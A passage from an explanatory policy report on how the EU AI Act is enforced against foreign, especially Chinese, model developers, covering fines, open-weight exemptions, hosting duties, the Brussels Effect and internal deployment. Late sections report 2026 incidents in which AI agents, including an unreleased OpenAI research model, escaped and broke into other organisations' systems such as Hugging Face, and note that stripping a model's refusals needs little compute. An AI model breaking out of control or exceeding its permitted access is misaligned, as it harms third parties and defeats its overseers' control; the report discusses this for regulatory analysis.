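As far as public reports show, by early December the Commission had not fined any model provider, restricted any model or ordered one off the market. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

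### Has any Chinese developer received a request?

Nobody outside the Commission and the companies seems to know whether the EU rules are followed and enforced equally across American, Chinese and European developers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in August that the recipients of the requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia, but did not name them. "Asia" could mean China, South Korea, Japan or all three.

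Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers were among the recipients. The copyright requests went to companies without a published summary, which in August included nearly every large Chinese developer. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek all appeared in the audit between August and December, as one would expect if they had received letters and responded. But they may equally have published because they were releasing new models, or the auditors may have searched harder.

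The AI Office is small for the number of developers it covers. In June 2026 Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models, which may be the same unit at a different time, had 36 people according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 outside experts can help, but most of its members have full-time jobs at universities. By October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

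A team of about 40 can't examine every model on the European market, so it has to choose which ones to examine. It will get more answers per hour of work from a company with an office in Dublin and a policy team in Brussels than from one that doesn't respond to its inquiries.

### What can a regulator do to a company with nothing in Europe?

European data protection authorities have faced this problem for years, and two of their cases show what might happen under the AI Act.

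Clearview AI is an American company that built a facial recognition database from billions of photos it collected online. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking the GDPR. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has apparently paid none of the total of almost €96 million. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

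The authorities can't easily collect Clearview's fines. The company has no known European bank account or building to seize, and American courts generally refuse to enforce another government's fines. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's managers personally liable, and the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in 2025. Such steps might trouble managers who want to travel to Europe or own property there.

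But Clearview had no European business to lose. A developer covered by the AI Act's model duties usually has some, so the Commission can threaten its European sales even if it can't collect a fine. That threat is weak against a developer that cares little about those sales, as DeepSeek's case showed.

DeepSeek's app became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but that Italians could still use the service through DeepSeek's website.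 On 30 January it banned the company from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force a year later. DeepSeek made some changes, and in late May 2025 it appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires. But it moved much faster in South Korea, where it worked with the privacy regulator and restored its service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to how much the company wanted each market. They also note that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model, while its share of Western markets stayed low, which suggests that losing Italy would do it little harm.

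By contrast, OpenAI cooperated after the Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023, which got the service back into the Italian market within weeks. The Garante still fined the company €15 million in December 2024 for its earlier conduct, and OpenAI appealed.

The AI Office would have similar options against a model provider with no European assets. It could request documents from the provider's authorised representative, if there is one, but it could not collect fines from the representative, because the Act's fines for breaches of the model duties fall on the provider. It could also order the model off the market and rely on companies with European assets, such as app stores and cloud providers, to stop offering it. The Berlin data protection authority tried something like this when it reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. None of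 this would remove copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI, by contrast, names its Dublin subsidiary as the model's provider in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), and says that it needs no authorised representative because the provider is established in the EU. The Commission can therefore address any fine to an Irish company with offices and contracts in Europe.

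### Does scrutiny follow cooperation or risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both codes, told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, and handed over documents voluntarily. They then became the only developers publicly reported to be under investigation. A rival developer could conclude that it is safer to sign nothing and stay quiet. If cooperating does make investigation more likely, a rule that applies equally in law will burden the companies that take it seriously, which are currently mostly American and European.

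The details of the enforcement record don't fit this explanation very well. In August the Commission left out some developers because they had been in close contact with it, and sent copyright requests to those that had not answered informal questions, so cooperation seems to have spared some companies a formal letter. Anthropic is also an awkward example of a cooperative company, since earlier in the year it had resisted the Commission's requests for access to Mythos.

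A simpler explanation is that officials are asking about the most serious known incidents. The October and November questions were about agents that broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies develop some of the most capable models in the world. The Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October for a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*), so the subject was clearly a priority in itself. Aircraft and medicines regulators also question the companies involved after an accident.

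Meta's case is some evidence that incidents alone did not decide which companies faced questions. Borak lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models had been involved in recent hacking incidents, but no public report names it as a target of the later questions. Its incident may have been less serious, or it may have received questions that nobody has reported.

The two explanations also overlap, because the Commission mostly learns about incidents from the companies. A developer that watches its agents closely and reports what they do will have more known incidents than one that doesn't. If a Chinese laboratory's agent had escaped during a test in Hangzhou and broken into a company in Vietnam, the laboratory would probably not have told anyone in Brussels, and the AI Office would have had nothing to ask about. Risk can explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are under scrutiny,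 but that risk is known partly because they were open about it.

On balance, recent incidents seem to explain the choice of targets better than a preference for easy targets does, though the evidence is thin, covering four months and two named companies. The Commission could settle part of the question by naming the companies that received its August requests. If Alibaba and Moonshot are among them, officials have been asking the same of Chinese developers as of American ones. If neither is, despite their capable models and missing summaries, the case that the AI Office pursues the developers it can reach would be much stronger.

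Even impartial scrutiny could lead to unequal penalties. If the Commission fined OpenAI and DeepSeek for the same breach, OpenAI would have to pay the fine or challenge it in the EU's courts. DeepSeek could also refuse to pay and give up its European sales, which so far have been a small part of its business.

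## What happens when a foreign model can simply be downloaded?

A market-access rule works by controlling supply, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes its model's weights. Anyone can then copy the files, run them on their own computers and pass them on. The AI Act still applies to the developer, but neither the developer nor the Commission can decide who in Europe keeps using the model.

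Suppose the Commission orders a laboratory in Hangzhou to take two models off the EU market. The laboratory sells one only through an API, so it can withdraw that model the same day by closing its European accounts. It published the other model's weights six months ago. The repository hosting them can delete them, but a hospital in Munich that has already downloaded them can keep running its copy. Anyone who wants a new copy can probably find one on a site outside Europe.

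Downloaded copies of a model stay in use even if the developer refuses to pay a fine or leaves Europe. A Spanish company may also build a product on a model whose developer has never sought European customers. The threat of losing the European market means little to a developer that earns nothing from downloads.

Withdrawal still has some effect. The developer may stop updating the model for Europeans, and most businesses will want something better within a year or two. But a copy that can help somebody attack a power grid remains dangerous even after newer models are released.

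### What the open-source exemptions waive

The Act requires less of developers that release models under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or information for companies that build products on the model (Article 53(2)), or appoint an authorised representative (Article 54(6)). They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission explains that publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

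Waiving the requirement to appoint a representative removes the only duty that applies solely to foreign providers. A small open-source developer in Hangzhou therefore has the same duties as one in Lyon, but if it ignores the two that remain, the AI Office has nobody in the EU to contact.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

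- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- extra conditions for companies with more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid some dangerous uses, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

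The developer can't charge for the model either. Charging includes offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising, or requiring personal data for any purpose other than security. Optional paid services are allowed, so a developer that publishes its weights and also sells API access to the same model should still qualify.

An open-weight model is therefore not always open-source in the EU's sense. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which easily qualifies because it requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, which is one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term.

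The exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models. Lawmakers justified the exemptions by the transparency of open release, but published weights don't show whether the developer tested the model for, say, help with biological weapons. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, and the developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. Recital 112 of the Act acknowledges that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. One of the heavier duties, protecting the model from theft, makes sense only until the provider publishes the weights.

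### Who is responsible for a downloaded model?

What happens depends on what the developer's licence allows and what the European company does with the model. The table shows how the Commission's guidelines apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou and a company in Munich.

| Situation | Provider of the model | What the Munich company must do |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory uploads the weights for everyone, and the company runs them for its own staff | The laboratory | Meet the duties of a business user |
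| The company builds the unmodified model into a chatbot and sells it | The laboratory | Meet the duties for the chatbot, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI |
| The licence clearly excludes the EU, but the company sells a product built on the model there | The company | Meet the model duties as well as those for the product |
| The company retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | The company, for the modified version | Meet the model duties for its changes, and the systemic-risk duties if the original model had them |

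The repository is not the provider in any of these cases. A cloud company that rents out access to an unmodified open model apparently isn't the provider either, because it didn't develop the model.

Meta has tried to exclude Europe through its licences. The licences for the 2024 Llama 3.2 models that handle images as well as text, and for Llama 4 in 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based mainly there. But they allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on the models. A Texas company could therefore sell an app in Germany that used Llama 4, even though a Berlin company could not lawfully build it.

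That probably wouldn't free Meta from the Act. The European Commission expects an exclusion to cover use of the model in the EU, including its integration into products meant for the EU market, but Meta's terms permitted that. The exclusion put European app makers at a disadvantage to their American competitors. If Meta had excluded Europe completely, the Texan company would have become the provider.

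A company that builds a product on an open model may know little about how the model was trained. The provider of a closed model must tell the company about the model's abilities and limits, but an exempt open-source developer doesn't have to. The company's own duties are the same in both cases. As Zhang points out, the Act's rules on disclosing and marking AI-generated content also apply to products built on open models. If the product is for a sensitive use such as hiring, the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. A company that thinks a model's developer is breaking the Act can complain to the AI Office, but it may not get the information it needs.

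### When does modifying a model make a company its provider?

Very few companies will modify a model enough to become its provider. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a third is 1.1 × 10^24. If a company further trains the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents, it uses about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is about 500 times too little. It would need roughly 5 trillion tokens to cross the line.

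If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A company modifying a model of DeepSeek-V3's design would cross that threshold by training it on about 150 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make its European customers responsible for much smaller changes.

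A company that becomes the provider only has to document its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on all the heavier duties for the modified version.

The compute test is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's refusals usually takes very little training. In principle, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat somebody who made a safe model dangerous with little compute as a provider, but only if it could identify them.

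### How much do Europeans use Chinese models?

The best available figures suggest that German companies rarely use Chinese AI knowingly. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), a survey by Germany's digital industry association, found that 2% of companies using AI used DeepSeek and 1% used Alibaba's Qwen, far fewer than used the leading American products.

The survey may miss companies that use Chinese models without knowing it, because a business that buys a chatbot or a coding tool often can't tell which model it uses. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about this unwitting use.

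Chinese models are easy to get from European suppliers. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) found that the cloud companies OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom offer them. Mistral itself offers GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The university computing centre in Göttingen, whose AI service has federal funding, provides DeepSeek and six Qwen models to researchers and students. These examples don't show how many people choose the Chinese models over the others available.

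Siemens is a weaker example of European industry adopting Chinese AI than its popularity suggests. Despite Zhang's report, Siemens itself says only that it is exploring how Qwen could support the software that manufacturers use to manage products from design onwards. The cloud service it is developing with Alibaba is for customers in China.

Ecosia, a German search engine, is a clearer case. It replaced OpenAI with Mistral in May 2026 and by October was using Qwen, GLM and Kimi through the European platform Melious, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models including Qwen, GLM and* (2026) and Yang's *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (2026). Yang reports that the change halved Ecosia's costs. Ecosia's chief executive, Christian Kroll, complained that Mistral's servers were overloaded and said its models were a year behind the competition.

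EU bodies are testing Chinese models too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has included them in a study of leading American, European and Chinese systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple. The Commission says it doesn't plan to use the models in its daily work.

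### Who gains from free models?

Chinese developers save little money through the exemptions, because documentation is cheap compared with training a large model. European open-source developers get the same exemptions.

The larger advantage comes from weak enforcement. Mistral, which released the trillion-parameter open-weight model Large 4 in October, is based in Paris and can't ignore an order from the Commission. If a Chinese developer of a similar model skipped the safety tests, European clouds could keep renting out its model, and customers like Ecosia could keep choosing it over Mistral's. Only Mistral would reliably pay for the tests, even though the law would apply equally to both developers.

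The Chinese developer doesn't necessarily collect the money Mistral loses. Under a permissive licence, Melious owes Qwen's developers nothing when it serves Qwen to Ecosia. The developer may gain reputation and outside improvements to its model, and some people who try the free version may later pay for its API. The Chinese government may also value the influence. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* argues that Beijing is focusing mainly on spreading its technology around the world. So open weights can put European model developers at a disadvantage without making their Chinese rivals much richer.

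Other European companies benefit. Kroll sees open models as a chance for Europe, which missed the first phase of AI development, to use advanced models without spending billions on training its own. According to Zhang, the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, though companies that publicise such savings are probably not typical. A downloaded copy also protects a business from suddenly losing access, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, when American export controls briefly took its Fable 5 model offline worldwide. Europe has many more companies that use or host models than companies that train them, so cheap foreign models may well be worth more to its economy than the sales Mistral loses.

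Openness also makes outside scrutiny easier, because European officials can do much of the testing themselves even if the developer doesn't respond to them. The Joint Research Centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and hasn't asked their developers for special access, whereas the Commission had to press Anthropic for access to Mythos.

This kind of scrutiny has limits. Stanciuc notes that safety and security aren't the main focus of the centre's tests, and someone also has to act on the results. Mendès France collected more than 4,400 answers to questions on subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Qwen 3.5, running at OVHcloud, repeated the Chinese government's position or refused to answer about two-thirds of the time. None of the hosts that Mendès France checked warned customers about this. The Act's systemic-risk duties mainly address dangers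 other than political bias, but hosts could also fail to warn customers about a more serious fault.

Chinese models can also influence European ones. The developers of Amália, a Portuguese state-funded model, used DeepSeek to generate some of their safety training data and an Alibaba tool to sort it. Amália answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about matters such as the camps in Xinjiang and the shootings of June 1989, while EuroLLM, the European model it is based on, never answered "no". Mendès France could discover this because both models were available to outsiders and Amália's developers had published how they built it.

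### Could duties on hosts or business users close the gap?

European regulators could turn to companies they can reach, such as repositories, cloud providers and the businesses that use the models. These companies would then be responsible for a foreign developer's model, much as an importer is responsible for a foreign manufacturer's toys.

A rule could require repositories such as Hugging Face to check that each large model names its provider and has a training summary, and to remove any model that the Commission recalls. Software could do most of the checking. The Commission might already be able to demand removals under the Digital Services Act, which the Berlin authority used against DeepSeek's app, though it's unclear whether a court would treat a model file as illegal content. People could still download a removed model elsewhere, for instance from Alibaba's repository, ModelScope.

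Cloud providers are a better enforcement target for the largest models, because few businesses can run these themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Most small companies will rent access instead. If European clouds had to stop serving a recalled model, many of its business users would lose it quickly. A determined company could still rent bare servers and load the model itself, and the cloud provider might never know.

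Cloud providers could cheaply remove recalled models and tell customers which documents are missing, but testing every model would be expensive. If one set of tests costs €500,000 and ten providers must each run it, they spend €5 million to learn roughly the same thing. A European provider that earns €1 million a year from the model would spend half of that on the tests, while an American provider that earns €50 million from it would spend 1%. It would make more sense for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre to test the model once and publish the results.

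Putting the duty on **business users** would reach the companies that run their own copies, but it would also burden the largest number of companies. A manufacturer with 50 employees can't reconstruct how a laboratory in Hangzhou trained its model, and it has no contract entitling it to that information. It could record which models it uses and stop using any that are recalled, and requiring that seems reasonable. If it had to produce the missing documentation, it would probably replace the free model with paid access from a large developer that handles the paperwork, most likely an American one.

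## How far does selling into a market give power over what a developer does elsewhere?

A market-access rule changes what a foreign developer does in other countries only if the developer enters the regulated market and finds it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to keep a separate version for that market. Developers follow some duties worldwide for this reason, but they follow others only in the regulated market, or stay out of that market to avoid them. A duty attached to sales has little effect on a model that its developer never sells there.

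### Two comparisons

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the choice as two decisions. A developer decides whether to sell in the regulated market at all, and it will if

profit from local sales > cost of complying there.

It also decides whether to sell the compliant version in other countries. It will if

extra cost of running two versions > extra cost of complying everywhere.

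A developer that runs two versions may have to maintain separate software or even train separate models. If it complies everywhere instead, it takes on costs that grow with its sales outside the regulated market, and it may lose customers there who like the compliant version less. It doesn't have to pay again for fixed work such as documentation.

Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies really make both decisions at the same time. A developer that enters must pay for either two versions or worldwide compliance, so it will enter only if

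profit from local sales > cost of complying there + the cheaper of those two extra costs.

In an invented example, a developer would make €80 million a year in the regulated country before paying for compliance. The table shows its best choice under three duties.

| Duty | Complying there | Running two versions | Complying everywhere | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on outputs | €1 million | €1 million | €20 million | Enter, and label only there |
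| Safety test of the model | €10 million | €50 million | €2 million | Enter, and sell the tested model everywhere |
| Limits on training data | €5 million | €100 million | €150 million | Stay out |

A developer can easily confine a label to one market, because its software can check where a user is and show the label only to people in Europe. The developer might still show the label everywhere if customers came to see it as a sign of honesty, but it would have no technical need to.

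A safety test is different because a model that can help somebody make a nerve agent in Spain can also do so in Brazil. The developer runs the test once, and if it retrains the model to remove the danger, customers everywhere get the safer model. But a developer could add a filter only for European users, or start selling in America before the European tests finish. Running two versions would then cost far less than the €50 million in the table.

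Limits on training data are the hardest to confine to one market, because the developer would have to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", a change so early in development that the company must duplicate nearly everything after it. In the example, even the cheaper way of entering costs €105 million, so the developer stays out. If worldwide compliance cost only €60 million, it would enter and apply the limits everywhere. A duty that is hard to confine to one market can therefore spread worldwide or drive the developer away, depending on how much it costs.

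The AI Act's own rules on training data are mild by comparison. Providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and under recital 106 the policy should cover training that took place outside Europe. A developer that wanted to respect European publishers' opt-outs in one model and ignore them in another would need two datasets and two training runs, so most would probably use one dataset.

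### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford set out the theory behind these comparisons in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she gives five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread through the market:

- a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to leave it
- institutions with the capacity to write and enforce rules
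- the political will to make those rules strict
- a target that can't move away, as consumers can't but capital can
- products or conduct that companies can't easily divide between markets.

Bradford considers the last condition the most useful for explaining why companies apply only some rules globally. The obstacle to dividing a product may be legal, as with a merger of two global companies, which can't go ahead in one country but not another. It may be technical, if a company can't separate its European users' data from everyone else's. Or it may be economic, if making two versions is possible but making one is much cheaper. Some companies also keep a single standard to protect their reputation.

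AI partly meets these conditions. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the global AI market, which is a large share but leaves most sales elsewhere. A developer can move its training runs out of Europe but not its European customers, so a rule on sales there is harder to escape than a rule on training there.

Privacy law shows that a rule can meet the conditions and still spread only partially. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study of popular websites after the GDPR, in which only 58% offered Americans both the right to erase their data and the right to take it elsewhere.

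### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. They studied the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which had no duties for general-purpose models, though they thought lawmakers might add some.

| Forecast in 2022 | Events by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will probably follow the EU's high-risk rules worldwide for some products, such as medical devices | The EU has postponed those rules | Untested |
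| Some general-purpose models will probably follow EU rules worldwide, depending partly on whether the Act covers them | The Act covers them, and most leading Western developers signed the Code of Practice | Partly right |
| US federal law is unlikely to copy the EU, but California might | California and New York have their own laws, and the President has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws | Mostly right |
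| China is more likely than the United States to copy parts of EU law | China issued its own generative AI rules in 2023, before the EU Act passed | Not borne out for generative AI |
| Companies may take longer to launch in the EU | Several AI products arrived months late | Right, but mostly because of other laws |

The postponement matters most for the forecast because it delays the rules for high-risk products, about which Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the main rules now start in December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. Until the rules start, companies don't have to follow them and so can't spread them to other markets. The delay also weakens Bradford's third condition, since a company that expects further postponements has less reason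 to redesign its products worldwide.

For general-purpose models, signatures on the Code are weak evidence of a Brussels Effect, because several signatories were already testing their models for dangerous abilities and might have continued without it. The training-data summaries are better evidence. Most appeared only around the date when the Commission could start issuing fines, and they cover models sold worldwide. An American novelist can now read them, though no US federal law required them. This is a real effect outside Europe, but a small one because the summaries are so vague.

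California's law resembles the EU's safety rules, but Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether one government is imitating another or both are responding to the same problem.

One of their assumptions about China is out of date. They thought EU rules were less likely to change what Chinese companies sold at home, because most of the dominant companies didn't operate abroad and those that did already sold separate products there. DeepSeek and Alibaba now have users across the world, many of them running downloaded models. That gives the EU more Chinese products to regulate, but not necessarily more influence over what their developers do in China.

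### Critics of the theory

Some critics doubt that the AI Act's rules will spread far beyond the EU. Alex Engler predicted only a limited Brussels Effect in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings), and Almada and Radu argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the Act can even reduce the global reach of EU policy.

Others accept that EU rules spread but object to how this happens. ITIF argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that the EU uses market access to impose its rules on countries whose citizens had no say in them. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, say that Bradford mistakes companies' fear of penalties for approval of European values. They point out that Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has incurred more than €2.5 billion in GDPR fines.

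The criticism seems somewhat unfair to Bradford. She says in the interview that market forces alone are enough, though she thinks companies also gain from being associated with European values. The two accounts lead to different expectations. A company that complies only to avoid a loss will stop when it finds a cheap way to treat Europeans separately, while one that wants a reputation for safety may continue. Mei and Broyde's account fits the AI industry better so far, because companies have often made separate arrangements for Europe.

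### Late launches in Europe

The clearest of these arrangements is to launch later in Europe, which lets a developer earn money elsewhere while it works out what European law requires.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly four months | GDPR |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | GDPR |
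| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Five months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under three months | None clearly named |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | About three months | Digital Markets Act |

Google held back Bard in Europe after the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information about privacy. Meta paused its assistant's European launch in June 2024, when the same authority asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed its own European delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to make some of their features work with rivals' products. Apple said this requirement could compromise its users' privacy and security.

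The AI Act's model duties can't directly explain the first four delays, because those duties did not apply until August 2025. Companies may have been preparing for them, but OpenAI also held Sora back from Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply.

Meta went further in July 2024, when it said it would withhold from the EU open-weight models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was again about using Europeans' data for training. It carried out the decision through the Llama licences described earlier.

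Companies' explanations for delays may be biased, because a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. Translation work or a shortage of computing power may also contribute to a delay. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the withheld features would harm competition. Still, Google and Meta changed their plans after a regulator intervened, so the law caused at least part of those delays.

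Some delayed products also differed from the versions released elsewhere. Meta AI launched in the EU with only its text features, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on its European users' data. Meta kept training on Americans' public posts, so European law changed how it used Europeans' data but hardly affected how it used anyone else's.

### Activities outside the rule

A developer that complies fully in Europe still has a good deal of freedom elsewhere. It can sell a less carefully tested model in its home market, as long as it doesn't supply that model in the EU. If the large Hangzhou laboratory imagined earlier trained one model for China and another for export, the AI Act would cover only the export model. This would give some relief to a government worried about its developers losing customers at home, but would not help one worried about the laboratory's best model.

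The EU has also chosen to exclude AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, under Article 2(3). The exclusion covers European armed forces as well as foreign ones. It applies to systems, not models, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army must still meet the Act's duties for models. But a model that a foreign laboratory builds only for its own country's army never reaches the EU market.

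The Act also mostly doesn't cover research and training that never lead to supply in Europe. A laboratory could train a model far above the 10^25 threshold, use it to find better training methods, and sell the EU a smaller model built with what it learned. The laboratory would have to document and test the smaller model, but one of the main disputes about the Act is whether it would have any obligations for the larger one.

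### Models used only inside the developer

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it, and some models never go on sale. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. A laboratory can use its best model to help build the next one, so it could pull ahead in a race without selling anything.

Under Recital 97 of the Act, the model duties do not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds a third condition, that the model must not pose systemic risk. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties themselves.

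A leading laboratory's newest model will almost certainly be a systemic-risk model, so the laboratory can't rely on that exception. Its better argument is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 also ties the duties for models to placing a model on the market, whereas a company can become responsible for an AI system just by putting it into service, including for its own use.

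Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks this difference may not exempt the laboratory. Developers rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to tools and give it permission to act, which makes it part of an AI system. If the laboratory puts that system into service internally in the EU, the model inside it counts as placed on the market under recital 97. On Pistillo's reading, the only exemptions would be for testing before internal use begins and for systems built and used solely for scientific research.

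This argument depends on where the laboratory's staff are. If an American laboratory lets engineers in its Paris office use an unreleased coding agent, it has arguably put the agent into service in the EU. A laboratory in Hangzhou with no European staff has not done so, even if it uses an equally powerful agent in the same way. The American laboratory could avoid this by denying its Paris office access to the agent, but that would mainly hurt its European employees.

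The exemption for scientific research could also become a large loophole if it covered the development of commercial products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits. An AI developer could similarly describe almost any internal use of a model as research.

The 2026 incidents made this a practical question. OpenAI reported that a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

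Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

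The Commission's comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it does not fit the current text well. The model duties depend on supply in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into another company's servers is not being supplied to anyone. In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), Zhang Ying calls this reliance on market placement a structural gap. She contrasts it with American state laws, such as an Illinois measure that lists development as a trigger, though she notes that the main disclosure duties there still begin at deployment.

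The Commission has a stronger case when an incident involves a model already on sale. Because the Commission counts everything built on the same main training run as one model, the Act may also cover an unreleased version of a commercial model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to cover a model that shares nothing with a product sold in Europe and that no one in Europe uses.

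An amendment would still cover only developers with some connection to Europe. The EU could require developers that sell there to report on all their most capable models, including those they keep in-house, much as California requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use. A developer that sold nothing in Europe could ignore the requirement.

### Who can afford to stay out?

The size of a developer's business elsewhere matters a great deal only when a duty is hard to confine to one market. Suppose a training rule would cut a developer's profit by 5% wherever it applied, and a second model would cost €200 million a year. Two developers could each earn €100 million a year in the EU before the cost of complying.

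| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the EU | €100 million | €100 million |
| Profit elsewhere | €400 million | €3 billion |
| Cost of complying everywhere | €25 million | €155 million |
| Decision | Enter and comply everywhere | Stay out |

Developer B gives up the EU market because the rule would cost it more at home than it could earn there. Leaving also hurts it less, since the EU would have provided only about 3% of its profit, compared with 20% of Developer A's.

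Protection from foreign rivals at home also makes it safer for a developer to stay out of Europe. If its home market is open, a rival that sells in Europe can use its European profits to win over the developer's customers at home. Chinese developers face less of this risk, because China is closed in practice to the leading American chatbots. American developers also have a large home market, but they compete fiercely with each other there, and one that left Europe would lose its European customers to the others.

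Some Chinese developers depend on foreign sales, however. MiniMax earned roughly 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, according to its listing documents. It was the first Chinese developer whose training summary the Dublin auditors found. One company is weak evidence, but its behaviour is what the entry comparison would predict. DeepSeek, which quickly gave up the Italian market, has depended less on Western customers.

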